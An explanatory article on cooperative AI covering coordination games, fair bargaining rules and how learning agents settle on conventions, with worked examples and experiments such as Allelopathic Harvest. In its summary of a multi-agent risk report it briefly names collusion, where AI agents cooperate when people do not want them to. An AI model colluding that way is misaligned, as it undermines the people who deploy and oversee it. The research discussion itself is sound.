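# Fair and efficient conventions among learning AI agents

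## The question and the games used to study it

Cooperative AI studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. One open question in the field is whether software agents that learn from experience can settle on shared ways of acting that waste nothing and treat each party fairly. The question arises whenever two agents must choose the same option and each does better under a different one. Suppose two freight companies each build an agent to arrange joint deliveries. The agents must book every load in the same data format, and each company has already paid for systems that use a different format. Either format would work, but if each agent insists on its own company's format, no load moves, and if one agent always gives way, its company pays for the conversion every time.

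A *learning agent* is a program that adjusts its behaviour from experience to gain more *reward*, a number it receives after it acts. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action given what it has observed. In reinforcement learning, a standard way to build such agents, the program tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that brought more reward. Later rewards usually count for less because each further step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. An agent with a factor near 1 is in effect patient. An agent "prefers" an outcome only in the sense that it receives more reward there. A single agent in a fixed environment has a stable target to learn, but a second learner makes the target move, because each agent's reward now depends on what the other currently does.

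The freight agents need a *convention*, a stable shared way of acting that each agent follows because the others do, even though another way would also have worked. The idea owes most to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book analysed conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve coordination problems within a group. *Convention for One* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view in philosophy. The standard example, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), is which side of the road a country drives on. David Hume's example was two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without promising each other anything. Coordinating without promises matters for AI agents because agents from different makers may have no chance to agree on anything before they meet.

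The word "arbitrary" fits the freight case less well than the road case, because the companies care which format wins. Lewis's analysis still applies. It requires at least two *coordination equilibria*, arrangements in which nobody would be better off if any one party, oneself included, acted differently. Both agents using the first company's format is one such arrangement, because if either switched alone, both would be worse off, even the one that prefers the other format.

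People can sometimes settle on the same option without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Meeting there has no higher payoff than meeting elsewhere. It is a *focal point*, an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice that too. What stands out depends on the people, the time and the place, so two programs from different developers may share no focal point.

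### Three payoff tables

Game theory reduces such situations to a table. Two agents, Row and Column, each pick B or S without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists Row's reward, then Column's. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) compare three such games in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*.

Pure coordination:

| | Column: B | Column: S |
|---|---|---|
| Row: B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
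| Row: S | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Column: B | Column: S |
|---|---|---|
| Row: B | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row: S | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Column: B | Column: S |
|---|---|---|
| Row: B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row: S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but disagree about the composer. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced the game in 1957 as the Battle of the Sexes.

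A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In all three tables, both agents choosing B is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing S, because an agent that switches alone gets zero. An outcome is *efficient*, or Pareto-optimal, when no change would improve it for one agent without making another worse off. Every match in these tables is efficient and every mismatch is inefficient. In pure coordination, only efficiency matters because neither agent prefers one match to the other, but in Bach or Stravinsky, Row prefers to match on B and Column prefers to match on S.

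Suppose the agents in Bach or Stravinsky cannot coordinate and each randomises independently. There is exactly one equilibrium of this kind. Row will randomise only if B and S give it the same expected reward. If Column picks B with probability q, Row expects 3q from B and 2(1 − q) from S, and these are equal when q = 2/5. The same reasoning for Column shows that Row picks B with probability 3/5, so each agent picks its own favourite three times in five. They meet at B with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25, meet at S with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 6/25, and miss each other with probability 13/25. Row's expected reward is 3 × 6/25 + 2 × 6/25 = 1.2, and so is Column's. An agent that always gave in to a partner that never did would get 2.

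If both agents see the same coin flip, they can both choose B on heads and S on tails. They then always coordinate, and each expects (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, more than double what independent randomising yields. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of play in which agents follow a signal and none gains by ignoring it as long as the others follow it. Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1974. The equilibria in which both agents ignore the coin still exist, so using the coin is itself a convention that the agents have to reach.

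Stastny and colleagues call a two-player game symmetric if, for every attainable pair of rewards (a, b), the pair (b, a) is also attainable. Bach or Stravinsky is symmetric because both (3, 2) and (2, 3) are attainable. Stastny and colleagues argue that symmetric games offer natural focal points, because John Nash proved that every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium. But that equilibrium can be inefficient. In Bach or Stravinsky, equal treatment is efficient only with the coin. In a single round with no signal, the only equilibrium that treats the agents alike gives each an expected reward of 1.2, and both agents prefer either of the other two equilibria.

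In the asymmetric table, (4, 1) has no mirror image, so a fair coin now gives the agents unequal payoffs, 3 for Row and 1.5 for Column. Always choosing B gives the largest total, 5, but leaves Column with 1. Always choosing S gives each agent 2, for a total of 4. All three arrangements are efficient, and which is best depends on the *welfare function*, the rule used to score outcomes for the group as a whole. Independent randomising is still worse for both agents than any of these, giving Row 4/3 and Column 2/3.

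### Social dilemmas and bargaining problems

Much of the research on cooperation between learning agents has used a different kind of game, the *social dilemma*, in which each agent is tempted to act selfishly although all do better if all cooperate. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version used in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), two agents that cooperate get 1 each, two that defect get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 1.5 while its partner loses 0.5. Each agent gets more by defecting whatever its partner does, so both defect. The only difficulty is this temptation, since it is clear what cooperating would consist of.

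Stastny and colleagues define a *bargaining problem* as a game with several efficient equilibria over which the agents have conflicting preferences. Bach or Stravinsky is about the simplest case. Neither agent is tempted to cheat, since abandoning a match earns it nothing, but the agents still have to agree on which match to play, and talking may not get them there. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather that the other swerved. If the drivers had identical interests, an announcement would settle the matter, but in Chicken, when one driver announces that it will go straight, the other can pretend not to hear or not to believe it.

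Repeating the game removes the temptation to defect if the agents value future rewards enough. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. If γ is the discount factor, steady cooperation is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) to each agent. Defecting earns 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore holds as long as γ is at least 1/3.

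The same threat can also sustain unequal deals. Suppose the rule is that both agents cooperate in odd rounds, while in even rounds Row cooperates and Column defects. Row averages 0.25 a round and Column 1.25. Row still does better than the zero it would get after a breakdown, and with a discount factor of 0.77 or more, neither agent gains by breaking the rule. The deal is also efficient, because any improvement for Row would lower Column's payoff.

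The general result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If agents are patient enough, almost any average rewards can be stable, provided that the rewards are attainable and each agent gets more than the minimum its partner could force on it. In Bach or Stravinsky that minimum is 1.2. The stable conventions of the repeated game therefore include B in every round, S in every round, and B in seven rounds out of ten with S in the rest, which averages 2.7 for Row and 2.3 for Column. They also include a cycle of B, then S, then a deliberate mismatch, which gives each agent an average of only about 1.67 because both get nothing in a third of the rounds. A stable convention can therefore be inefficient or unfair. The theorem also doesn't predict which of these conventions a pair of agents will adopt, a problem known as *equilibrium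 selection*.

This makes the two classes of game harder to separate. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also has many efficient equilibria that the agents would rank differently. Researchers treat it as having one cooperative outcome because mutual cooperation in every round stands out as simple, equal and highest in total payoff. In the asymmetric table, no outcome stands out in this way, and agents that follow different but reasonable principles can fail to coordinate, which Stastny and colleagues call *normative disagreement*. A game can also belong to both classes if the agents are tempted to cheat and also disagree about terms.

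### The cooperative AI agenda

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues, most of them then at DeepMind, proposed that AI researchers treat cooperation as a subject in its own right, organised around four capabilities. *Understanding* means taking into account the consequences of one's actions and what other agents believe, want and are likely to do. For example, a self-driving car needs to allow for a pedestrian who is walking fast while looking at a phone. *Communication* is exchanging information and intentions, which requires enough common ground for sender and receiver to interpret a message the same way. *Commitment* is the ability to make credible promises and threats. One player can resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma by binding itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. *Institutions* are sets of rules that structure behaviour, from driving conventions to constitutions.

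Commitment also settles Chicken. If one driver visibly locks its steering wheel, the other's best choice is to swerve. They avoid a crash, and the driver that committed first gets the larger reward. A capability that secures an efficient outcome can therefore favour whoever uses it first, which is one reason to judge the efficiency and fairness of a proposed remedy separately.

Conventions are among the more informal institutions. Dafoe and colleagues describe them as self-enforcing patterns in beliefs, and distinguish them from *norms*, which add informal sanctions against violators. They link conventions with games of common interest and norms with games of mixed motives, where interests partly align and partly conflict. Bach or Stravinsky doesn't fit this division well, because its motives are mixed, yet once the agents have chosen the same option, the arrangement holds without sanctions.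 Any use for sanctions here would be in getting agents to a fair convention or deterring one of them from holding out for one that suits it better.

The 2020 agenda also argued about which games deserve attention. The best-known results in multi-agent learning, in chess, Go and two-player poker, came from zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues estimated from a rough keyword count that 10 to 15 per cent of multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics. Yet of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes, the great majority involve some common interest.

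Zero-sum games were attractive partly because their equilibria are interchangeable: if the two players follow their parts of different equilibria, the result is still an equilibrium. A developer can therefore train a strong agent without considering which opponent it will face. The equilibria in Bach or Stravinsky are not interchangeable. If Row plays its part of the B equilibrium and Column plays its part of the S equilibrium, both get zero.

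By 2020 the field was already moving towards games of pure common interest, such as the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked. Dafoe and colleagues wanted research to go further and study mixed-motive settings, where problems of trust, deception and commitment arise. They urged haste because cooperation builds on precedent, so early systems could lock later ones into poor equilibria.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity to which Macroscopic Ventures has committed 15 million dollars, now funds research in the field. Allan Dafoe is one of its trustees. The foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate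 when people do not want them to.

To illustrate miscoordination, they ran a driving experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other to move left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The result is little evidence of how often such clashes will occur, since the experimenters trained the clash in, but it does show that two conventions that each work well can fail badly when agents following different ones interact. The case was easy in one respect, because neither model had anything to gain from choosing one side over the other.

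Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to recede as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict, where greater capability may make outcomes worse. Bach or Stravinsky falls under conflict because they define it as any inefficient outcome in a mixed-motive setting. This definition covers efficiency but not fairness. If two agents always choose B in the asymmetric game, the outcome is efficient and therefore not conflict, however little Column gets. Hammond and colleagues address fairness in their research directions, where they point to principles for selecting an equilibrium and to the long literature on bargaining. They concede that the idea of always being able to identify the right equilibrium is contentious.

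When self-interested developers build their agents independently, a remedy is unlikely to help if it requires every agent to run the same learning algorithm or changes the agents' objectives. Many of the methods that work in the laboratory do one or the other.

The funder's priorities have also shifted towards agents with differing goals. In *Research Grants 2025* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation told applicants that the most important cooperation failures occur when agents have different objectives, and that work on fully cooperative settings was much less likely to score highly. One high-priority area, described in the foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, was what AI systems tend to do, as opposed to what they can do. Examples of these tendencies include valuing a particular concept of fairness. Applicants also had to consider exploitation,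 because the foundation argued that few people would deploy an agent that cooperates unconditionally.

The emphasis moved to scale in June 2026, when the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* named four priorities for a world of many agents with many owners: realistic test environments; the science of agent networks; infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment; and oversight of deployed agent populations. Fair selection among equilibria is not one of them, although work on commitment is closely related.

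Researchers are still interested in the problem, however. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research gave a talk on equilibrium selection that August and proposed two lines of work. One is to design safe interventions that improve outcomes without anyone having to predict which equilibrium the agents will select. The other is to make language models better at reasoning about fair bargaining and equilibrium selection, with datasets and benchmarks to measure whether they improve.

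## What counts as fair when payoffs differ

In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, a match on B gives Row 4 and Column 1, and a match on S gives each player 2. Both outcomes are efficient, so the agents need a further rule to choose between them. Four such rules recur in research on learning agents, and they are easy to compare using a public lottery that picks B with probability p and S otherwise. Row then expects 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p, and Column expects p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. Taking turns in the same proportions would give the same long-run averages. John Nash allowed for lotteries in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), where a fair bargain may be an agreement to let chance decide who gains.

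Three of the four rules also depend on the *disagreement point*, which is what each agent receives if they reach no agreement. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes it in reinforcement learning terms as each agent's return if cooperation fails. Here it is (0, 0), the payoffs from a mismatch. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) notes that an agreement needs everyone's consent, so any one agent can cause disagreement alone. An agent therefore has no reason to accept less than its disagreement payoff.

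Write V₁ and V₂ for the agents' expected rewards and d₁ and d₂ for their fallbacks.

- The *utilitarian* rule picks the largest total, V₁ + V₂. The total here is 4 + p, so p = 1 and the agents always choose B.
- The *egalitarian* rule picks the efficient outcome with the largest minimum gain, min(V₁ − d₁, V₂ − d₂). Column never gets more than Row, so the rule maximises 2 − p. That gives p = 0, and the agents always choose S.
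- The *Nash* rule picks the largest product of gains, (V₁ − d₁)(V₂ − d₂). The product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p², which peaks at p = 1/2. The agents expect (3, 1.5).
- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky* rule gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain. If m₁ and m₂ are the most that each could get without pushing the other below its fallback, the rule picks the efficient outcome where (V₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (V₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂). The maxima here are 4 and 2, so (2 + 2p)/4 = (2 − p)/2. Again p = 1/2, and each agent gets three quarters of its maximum.

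The fallback can greatly affect which split counts as fair. Suppose Column's company could hire another carrier and earn 1 without Row. The Nash product becomes (2 + 2p)(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0, so Column now gets its preferred option every time. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shifts less, to p = 1/3. The utilitarian solution stays at p = 1, where Column gains nothing from the deal. So under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, what an agent gets depends partly on its bargaining position.

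The fallback isn't always obvious, either. Stastny and colleagues use (0, 0) for this game, but agents without an agreement might randomise independently and get (4/3, 2/3). Using that fallback changes the egalitarian rule's answer from p = 0 to p = 2/9 but doesn't change the answers of the other three rules.

### Comparing one agent's reward with another's

Doubling all of Column's rewards does not change Column's optimisation problem, since a policy that maximises a reward also maximises twice that reward. The expected rewards become (2 + 2p, 4 − 2p).

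| Rule | Original rewards | Column's rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | p = 1, giving (4, 1) | any p, since the total is always 6 |
| Egalitarian | p = 0, giving (2, 2) | p = 1/2, giving (3, 3) |
| Nash | p = 1/2, giving (3, 1.5) | p = 1/2, giving (3, 3) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | p = 1/2, giving (3, 1.5) | p = 1/2, giving (3, 3) |

If Column's original rewards are tripled instead, the utilitarian rule switches to p = 0 and the egalitarian rule moves to p = 4/5. Larger numbers thus help Column under the utilitarian rule and hurt it under the egalitarian one. A developer free to choose the scale of its agent's rewards would want to inflate them in the first case and shrink them in the second.

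The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules satisfy *independence of units*, which means that multiplying one agent's rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which outcome they select. Nash built this into his theory by representing preferences with a utility function, a numerical score derived from a person's choices between lotteries. Those choices don't determine the score's zero point or scale, so they don't show how a unit of one person's utility compares with a unit of someone else's.

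Familiar ideas of fairness seem to require comparing one agent's payoffs with another's. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asks what sense it makes to equate two meaningless numbers, or to add "apples to oranges". He also describes the opposing view, in which utilities measure willingness to pay on a common scale. If both freight agents receive reward in pounds saved, then (4, 1) saves more money in total than (2, 2), and doubling Column's numbers describes a different situation. If one agent's reward counts pounds and the other's counts punctual deliveries, the total has no unit. Developers can normalise the rewards first, but the normalisation they choose then affects which outcomes count as fair.

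Independence of units has a moral defence even where payoffs can be compared. Rachmilevitch suggests reading it as a principle of justice for dividing a resource, that nobody should get a larger share merely because the other party is willing to pay less for it. But a rule that satisfies independence of units can still treat people differently because of their attitudes to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over the tariff that the candidate may charge, between 0 and 1. The Nash rule sets it at 1/2 when both sides are neutral about risk. If the candidate is instead averse to risk, with a payoff equal to the square root of the tariff, the rule sets the tariff at 1/3, so the candidate gets worse terms for being more cautious.

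An old case from moral philosophy shows how much a fair split can depend on the scale used for payoffs. In 1955 Richard Braithwaite discussed two musicians who disturb each other when they play and must divide the time between them. In the version that Vanderschraaf (2018) uses in *Learning Bargaining Conventions*, Claudia playing alone is worth 1 to Claudia and 2/9 to Laura, and Laura playing alone is worth 1/2 to Claudia and 1 to Laura. If both play at once, Claudia gets 0 and Laura gets 1/9. The Nash rule gives Claudia only 1/14 of the time. Equalising the gains on this scale, which comes from Howard Raiffa, gives her 7/23, or about 30 per cent. Braithwaite also equalised gains, but he scaled the payoffs differently and gave her 16/43, or about 37 per cent.

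People who bargain seem to compare payoffs. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested the axioms on laboratory agreements. Their data supported efficiency and symmetry but rejected independence of units. Some pairs split the money equally even when that left one person with less than the fallback. In a further experiment, *On scale invariance*, Navarro and Veszteg also varied what the parties knew about each other, and independence of units held up when the relevant information was private. That makes sense, because people can only equalise two payoffs if they can see both. Many methods for learning agents assume that each agent knows the other's rewards, which is the condition under which people seem to compare payoffs.

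### Why symmetric games are easier

A rule is *impartial* if its choice depends only on the payoffs, not on which agent is called Row. Ordinary Bach or Stravinsky is symmetric, so if an impartial rule selects a single outcome, that outcome must stay the same when the agents are swapped, which requires equal rewards. The best such outcome is to choose between the two matches with a fair public coin. Every lottery between the two matches gives a total reward of 5, so under the utilitarian rule they are all tied for best, including the fair coin.

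All four rules above recommend the coin. Stastny and colleagues write that all impartial welfare functions do, which is slightly too strong. A function that scores each outcome by the reward of the better-off agent is impartial and ranks either match above the coin, though few people would call it fair.

In the asymmetric game, swapping the agents turns (4, 1) into (1, 4), which isn't a possible outcome of the game. Impartiality therefore doesn't require equal rewards here, but it can still exclude some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues describe a game whose matches pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). The better-off agent gets 15 in the first match and 11 in the second, and the worse-off agent gets 10 and 1, so any impartial rule that counts more reward as better ranks the first match higher. The same test can't rank (4, 1) against (2, 2), because moving from (2, 2) to (4, 1) gives the better-off agent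 2 more and the worse-off agent 1 less. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules rank these two outcomes differently, so normative disagreement is still possible.

Even the test on (15, 10) and (1, 11) requires Row's and Column's points to be comparable. Multiplying Column's rewards by ten changes the payoffs to (15, 100) and (1, 110). The better-off agent now does better in the second match, so the test no longer ranks one match above the other.

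The doubled table from the lottery example is symmetric, with matches worth (4, 2) and (2, 4). If units carry no information, the asymmetric game is therefore Bach or Stravinsky in different units. The only efficient and impartial outcome is then (3, 3), which is (3, 1.5) in the original units. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules agree here because every efficient, impartial rule that ignores units and selects a single outcome must choose p = 1/2.

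### Where the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules part

Most games can't be made symmetric by changing units, so Nash needed another axiom for them. Under *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, agents who would choose an outcome from a set of options should still choose it when other options are removed. Nash argued that two people who consider an outcome fair should be willing to promise not to pursue any other.

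To prove that these axioms allow only one rule, he first rescales the rewards so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product of gains is (1, 1). No attainable pair of rewards can then add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1, the maximum. The attainable set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set whose best total is 2, where efficiency and impartiality select (1, 1). Removing the extra options cannot change the choice, so (1, 1) is also the answer to the original problem.

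The lottery example shows why the extra axiom is controversial. Suppose a regulator forbids any deal in which Column expects less than 1.5, so that p cannot exceed 1/2. The Nash rule still selects (3, 1.5), because that outcome is still available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome changes because the most Row can hope for has dropped from 4 to 3, and equal fractions now require p = 2/7, which gives about (2.57, 1.71). Whether this change is right depends on whether Row's hope of getting 4 should count in its favour, given that Row could not have fully realised it anyway.

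Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that exactly one rule also satisfies a different list of four axioms. They replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a form of *resource monotonicity*, the principle that better options should not leave anyone worse off. The Nash rule violates this principle. Suppose there is no regulator and format B becomes cheaper for Column's company to adopt, so that a match on B pays (4, 1.4) instead of (4, 1). For any given reward to Row, Column can now get at least as much as before. But the Nash product, (2 + 2p)(2 − 0.6p), is now largest at p = 1, so the lower adoption cost reduces Column's expected reward from 1.5 to 1.4. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects p = 5/8, which gives expected rewards of (3.25, 1.625), so both agents gain.

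Stastny and colleagues say without qualification that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is resource monotonic, but it satisfies only a restricted form of the property. Roth's *An Impossibility Result* (1979) states the axiom only for pairs of games in which each agent's maximum is the same in both. The cheaper format meets that condition, since the maxima stay at 4 and 2. Lifting the regulator's ban doesn't meet it, and Column's reward under the rule drops from about 1.71 to 1.5 even though the change only adds options.

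All four rules are efficient and impartial, and they differ on the other three axioms as follows.

| Rule | Independence of units | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Resource monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Only if each agent's maximum is unchanged |

A developer who wants full monotonicity is thus pushed towards the egalitarian rule, and with it towards comparing rewards between agents.

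### Axioms and conventions

The best argument for settling fairness by axioms is that people can judge each axiom without knowing whom it will favour. A short list of modest principles then gives an answer in every game, even a new one, and developers who accept the same list will reach the same answer without negotiating. Axioms also let people criticise an established practice. Choosing B in every round is a stable convention, but someone who accepts Nash's axioms can still call it unfair to Column. However, there are several such lists. Nash's axioms and those of Kalai and Smorodinsky each single out one rule, and the rules conflict, so people who disagree about outcomes can end up disagreeing about axioms instead. Kıbrıs accepts that different applications may call for different axioms.

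The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf holds that the solutions to bargaining problems are themselves conventions, which agents can reach through learning and focal points. His view is strongest on the practical point that how well a rule serves an agent depends on the rule its partner follows. A proof that one rule is uniquely fair would not change this. Suppose Row follows the lottery with p = 1/2 while Column always chooses S. They fail to coordinate half the time and each averages 1, which is worse for both than if they shared either rule.

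Vanderschraaf also objects that the rival approach, which derives a solution from rationality alone, requires agents to know too much. It typically relies on common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Its results can also be fragile. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which two bargainers alternate offers, yields a unique split, but in a version with three, any efficient division can result.

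Vanderschraaf instead simulated agents that learn inductively from repeated play, and they arrived at a variety of conventions in the same problem. He concludes that two of these can become focal, equal shares of the good and equal gains in payoff, and that equal gains tend to prevail when the two differ. He takes this to support allowing comparisons of utility between people. In the lottery example, equal shares of the time would mean p = 1/2 and equal gains would mean p = 0.

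Other work casts doubt on that more specific conclusion. Bruner (2018), in *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms*, modelled the evolution of general rules for dividing things and found that the utilitarian solution had a privileged status because it was stable. *Convention, correlation and consistency* (2021) supports Vanderschraaf's criticism of the arguments for the Nash rule but finds potential weaknesses in his positive case for the egalitarian one. The conflicting models fit Vanderschraaf's broader claim that more than one rule can take hold. They also suggest that which rule does so depends on how the agents learn and what they are learning, so it is risky to treat a simulation's outcome as evidence of what is fair.

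Human bargainers don't always choose equality either. In *Focality and Efficiency-Equality Tradeoffs in Bargaining*, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2015) let pairs bargain freely over different sets of contracts. The pairs avoided inefficient equal contracts, and large proportions also passed over an equal, efficient contract for an unequal one with the largest total payoff, which resembles choosing (4, 1) over (2, 2). A larger proportion did so when the unequal contracts paid some players more, even where this increased inequality.

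The conventionalist account suits agents that have interacted before, or at least belong to a population in which a rule has already spread. Agents from separate developers may meet neither condition. A published set of axioms could serve as a focal point for them if both developers adopt the same set and agree on the fallback. For some rules, the developers would also have to agree on how to compare rewards.

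## How self-interested learners settle on a convention by trial and error

Agents can arrive at a convention even if their developers have agreed on nothing, because each agent can learn from how its earlier choices turned out. No agent has to consider the group's total payoff or any other agent's share. Suppose that many freight agents meet in changing pairs and that each repeats whichever of two formats has worked best for it so far. Their first choices are close to random, so one format gets a few more matches than the other by luck. The agents that matched keep using it, which makes it a slightly better choice for everyone they meet. Its lead grows until any agent that tries the other format does worse.

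In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) modelled this process as a coordination game that a large group plays many times, and called it *adaptive play*. Each player knows only part of what others have done, chooses the best reply to that record, and occasionally makes a mistake. The group can learn to coordinate this way without any common knowledge.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, assumed even less. Their agents go only by their own past rewards, so they don't need to know the payoff table or see what a partner chose. Under the *highest cumulative reward* rule, an agent switches options when the other option has brought it a larger total reward, over the period it remembers, than its current one. The rule suits cases where a designer cannot name the options in advance. Shoham and Tennenholtz imagine factory robots that must all adopt one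 of two attachment parts, both newer than the robots.

A run with six agents shows how the rule works when agents prefer different conventions. Agents 1, 2 and 3 get 2 from a match on B and 1 from a match on S. These payoffs are reversed for agents 4, 5 and 6. Each agent loses 1 in a mismatch. All agents start with the option they prefer, and they meet at random.

| Meeting | Pair | Result | Switches | Agents now using B |
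|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 1 and 4 | mismatch | both | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | match on B | none | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 2 and 5 | mismatch | 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | mismatch | 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 1 and 6 | mismatch | none | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 6 | 1 and 5 | mismatch | 1 | all |

In the first meeting both agents lose 1 point, and both switch because an untried option has a total of 0. The second meeting determines which convention the group settles on. Agents 2 and 3 happen to match on B, and the 2 points each gains outweigh the loss when it next meets an agent using S. Their partners in those later meetings have no earlier gain to offset the loss, so they switch to B. If agents 5 and 6 had met second instead, the same sequence with B and S swapped would have taken all six agents to S. Once everyone uses B, every meeting adds to B's total, so nobody switches,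 and agents 4, 5 and 6 permanently get half as much as the others.

The rule works only if agents change partners. If two agents start with different formats and meet only each other, their records are always mirror images, so they switch at the same time and never match.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that, for a class of symmetric games that includes pure coordination, a population following the rule will almost certainly reach a convention after enough meetings and then keep it. In these games, all workable conventions give the same reward, and each rewards all agents equally, so the theorem does not show whether learners would pick the better or fairer of two conventions. In 3,010 of 4,000 simulated trials with 100 agents, more than 85 per cent of the agents used the same option after 800 meetings. The number of such trials rose to 3,298 when agents erased their memories each time they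 switched options, because their old rewards came from a population that behaved differently.

### A convention the agents have to discover

Most coordination is harder than picking one of two labelled options. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) introduced Allelopathic Harvest, a game in which agents first have to find out that there is anything to coordinate on. Twenty-four agents share a field of 685 berry plants in five colours, with 137 plants of each colour at the start. An agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a ripe berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. It can recolour an unripe plant with a planting beam, and it can zap another agent out of the game for 200 of an episode's 8,000 steps.

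Berries ripen faster the more plants there are of the same colour, and the effect accelerates as the colour spreads. A field of a single colour therefore feeds everyone best, but the agents prefer different colours. In the standard version, there are five colours and four groups of six agents. Each group favours a different colour, and nobody favours the fifth. With two colours and two groups, the game has the same strategic structure as Bach or Stravinsky, except that an agent cannot choose an option in a single move and has to learn a long sequence of moves that amounts to choosing it.

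Each agent had its own neural network, began with random behaviour and saw only a small window of the field. The agents were *model-free* learners, meaning they gradually adjusted their estimates of which actions lead to reward without building a model of the world to plan with. Köster and colleagues wanted to know whether something like habit could produce conventions, since most theories explain them through either deliberate reasoning or evolution.

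They also proved that every single-colour field is efficient when tastes differ, and is a Nash equilibrium if one agent can recolour only a small part of the field and tastes are not too strong. Accordingly, when the experimenters started agents with four different favourites in an all-yellow field, the agents left it alone and ate as much as the game allowed. But the agents also failed to establish red when all of them favoured it. The yellow convention was then stable but wasteful, because an all-red field would have doubled everyone's reward per berry.

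When the field began with all five colours mixed, the agents did not reach a single colour, partly because of the *start-up problem*. Early planting achieves little unless others plant the same colour, and agents with different favourites plant over it. With four equal groups, no colour got far ahead, and the agents zapped one another more and ate less than agents who all shared one favourite.

The *free-rider problem* comes later. Planting takes time away from eating, while everyone shares the benefit of faster ripening. Even when all 24 agents had the same favourite colour, they stopped spreading the leading colour once it covered about 58 per cent of the field. Beyond that point, each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. Each further plant would have raised the ripening rate by more than the one before, so the agents stopped when the group had most to gain from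 more planting.

The conventions were also slow to change. In one variant, the experimenters trained 12 networks and drew from them at random to fill the 24 places in each episode, so the most common taste varied between episodes. The agents followed the average taste of the training population, although they could have learned to back whichever colour suited the group present.

### Whose convention wins

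A longer experiment in the berry game had a red group of 11 agents and three other groups of 5, 4 and 4. Every group began by planting its own colour. Green and yellow survived for a while as secondary colours, then support for yellow collapsed. The blue group, and later the yellow group, learned to plant red. Runs from other random starting points went similarly. The red group had fewer than half the agents, but once red berries ripened much faster, a steady supply of them worth 1 each could earn the other agents more than rare berries of their favourite colour worth 2 each. The smaller groups therefore gained by switching to red, although the red group got twice as much per berry.

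Köster and colleagues then varied the size of the largest group. Agents contributed almost nothing to spreading the leading colour when this group was below a threshold size, but above it their contributions could jump to the level where free-riding takes over. A large group seemed necessary for a productive convention but didn't guarantee one, since some populations with a large group stayed in the low-yield state.

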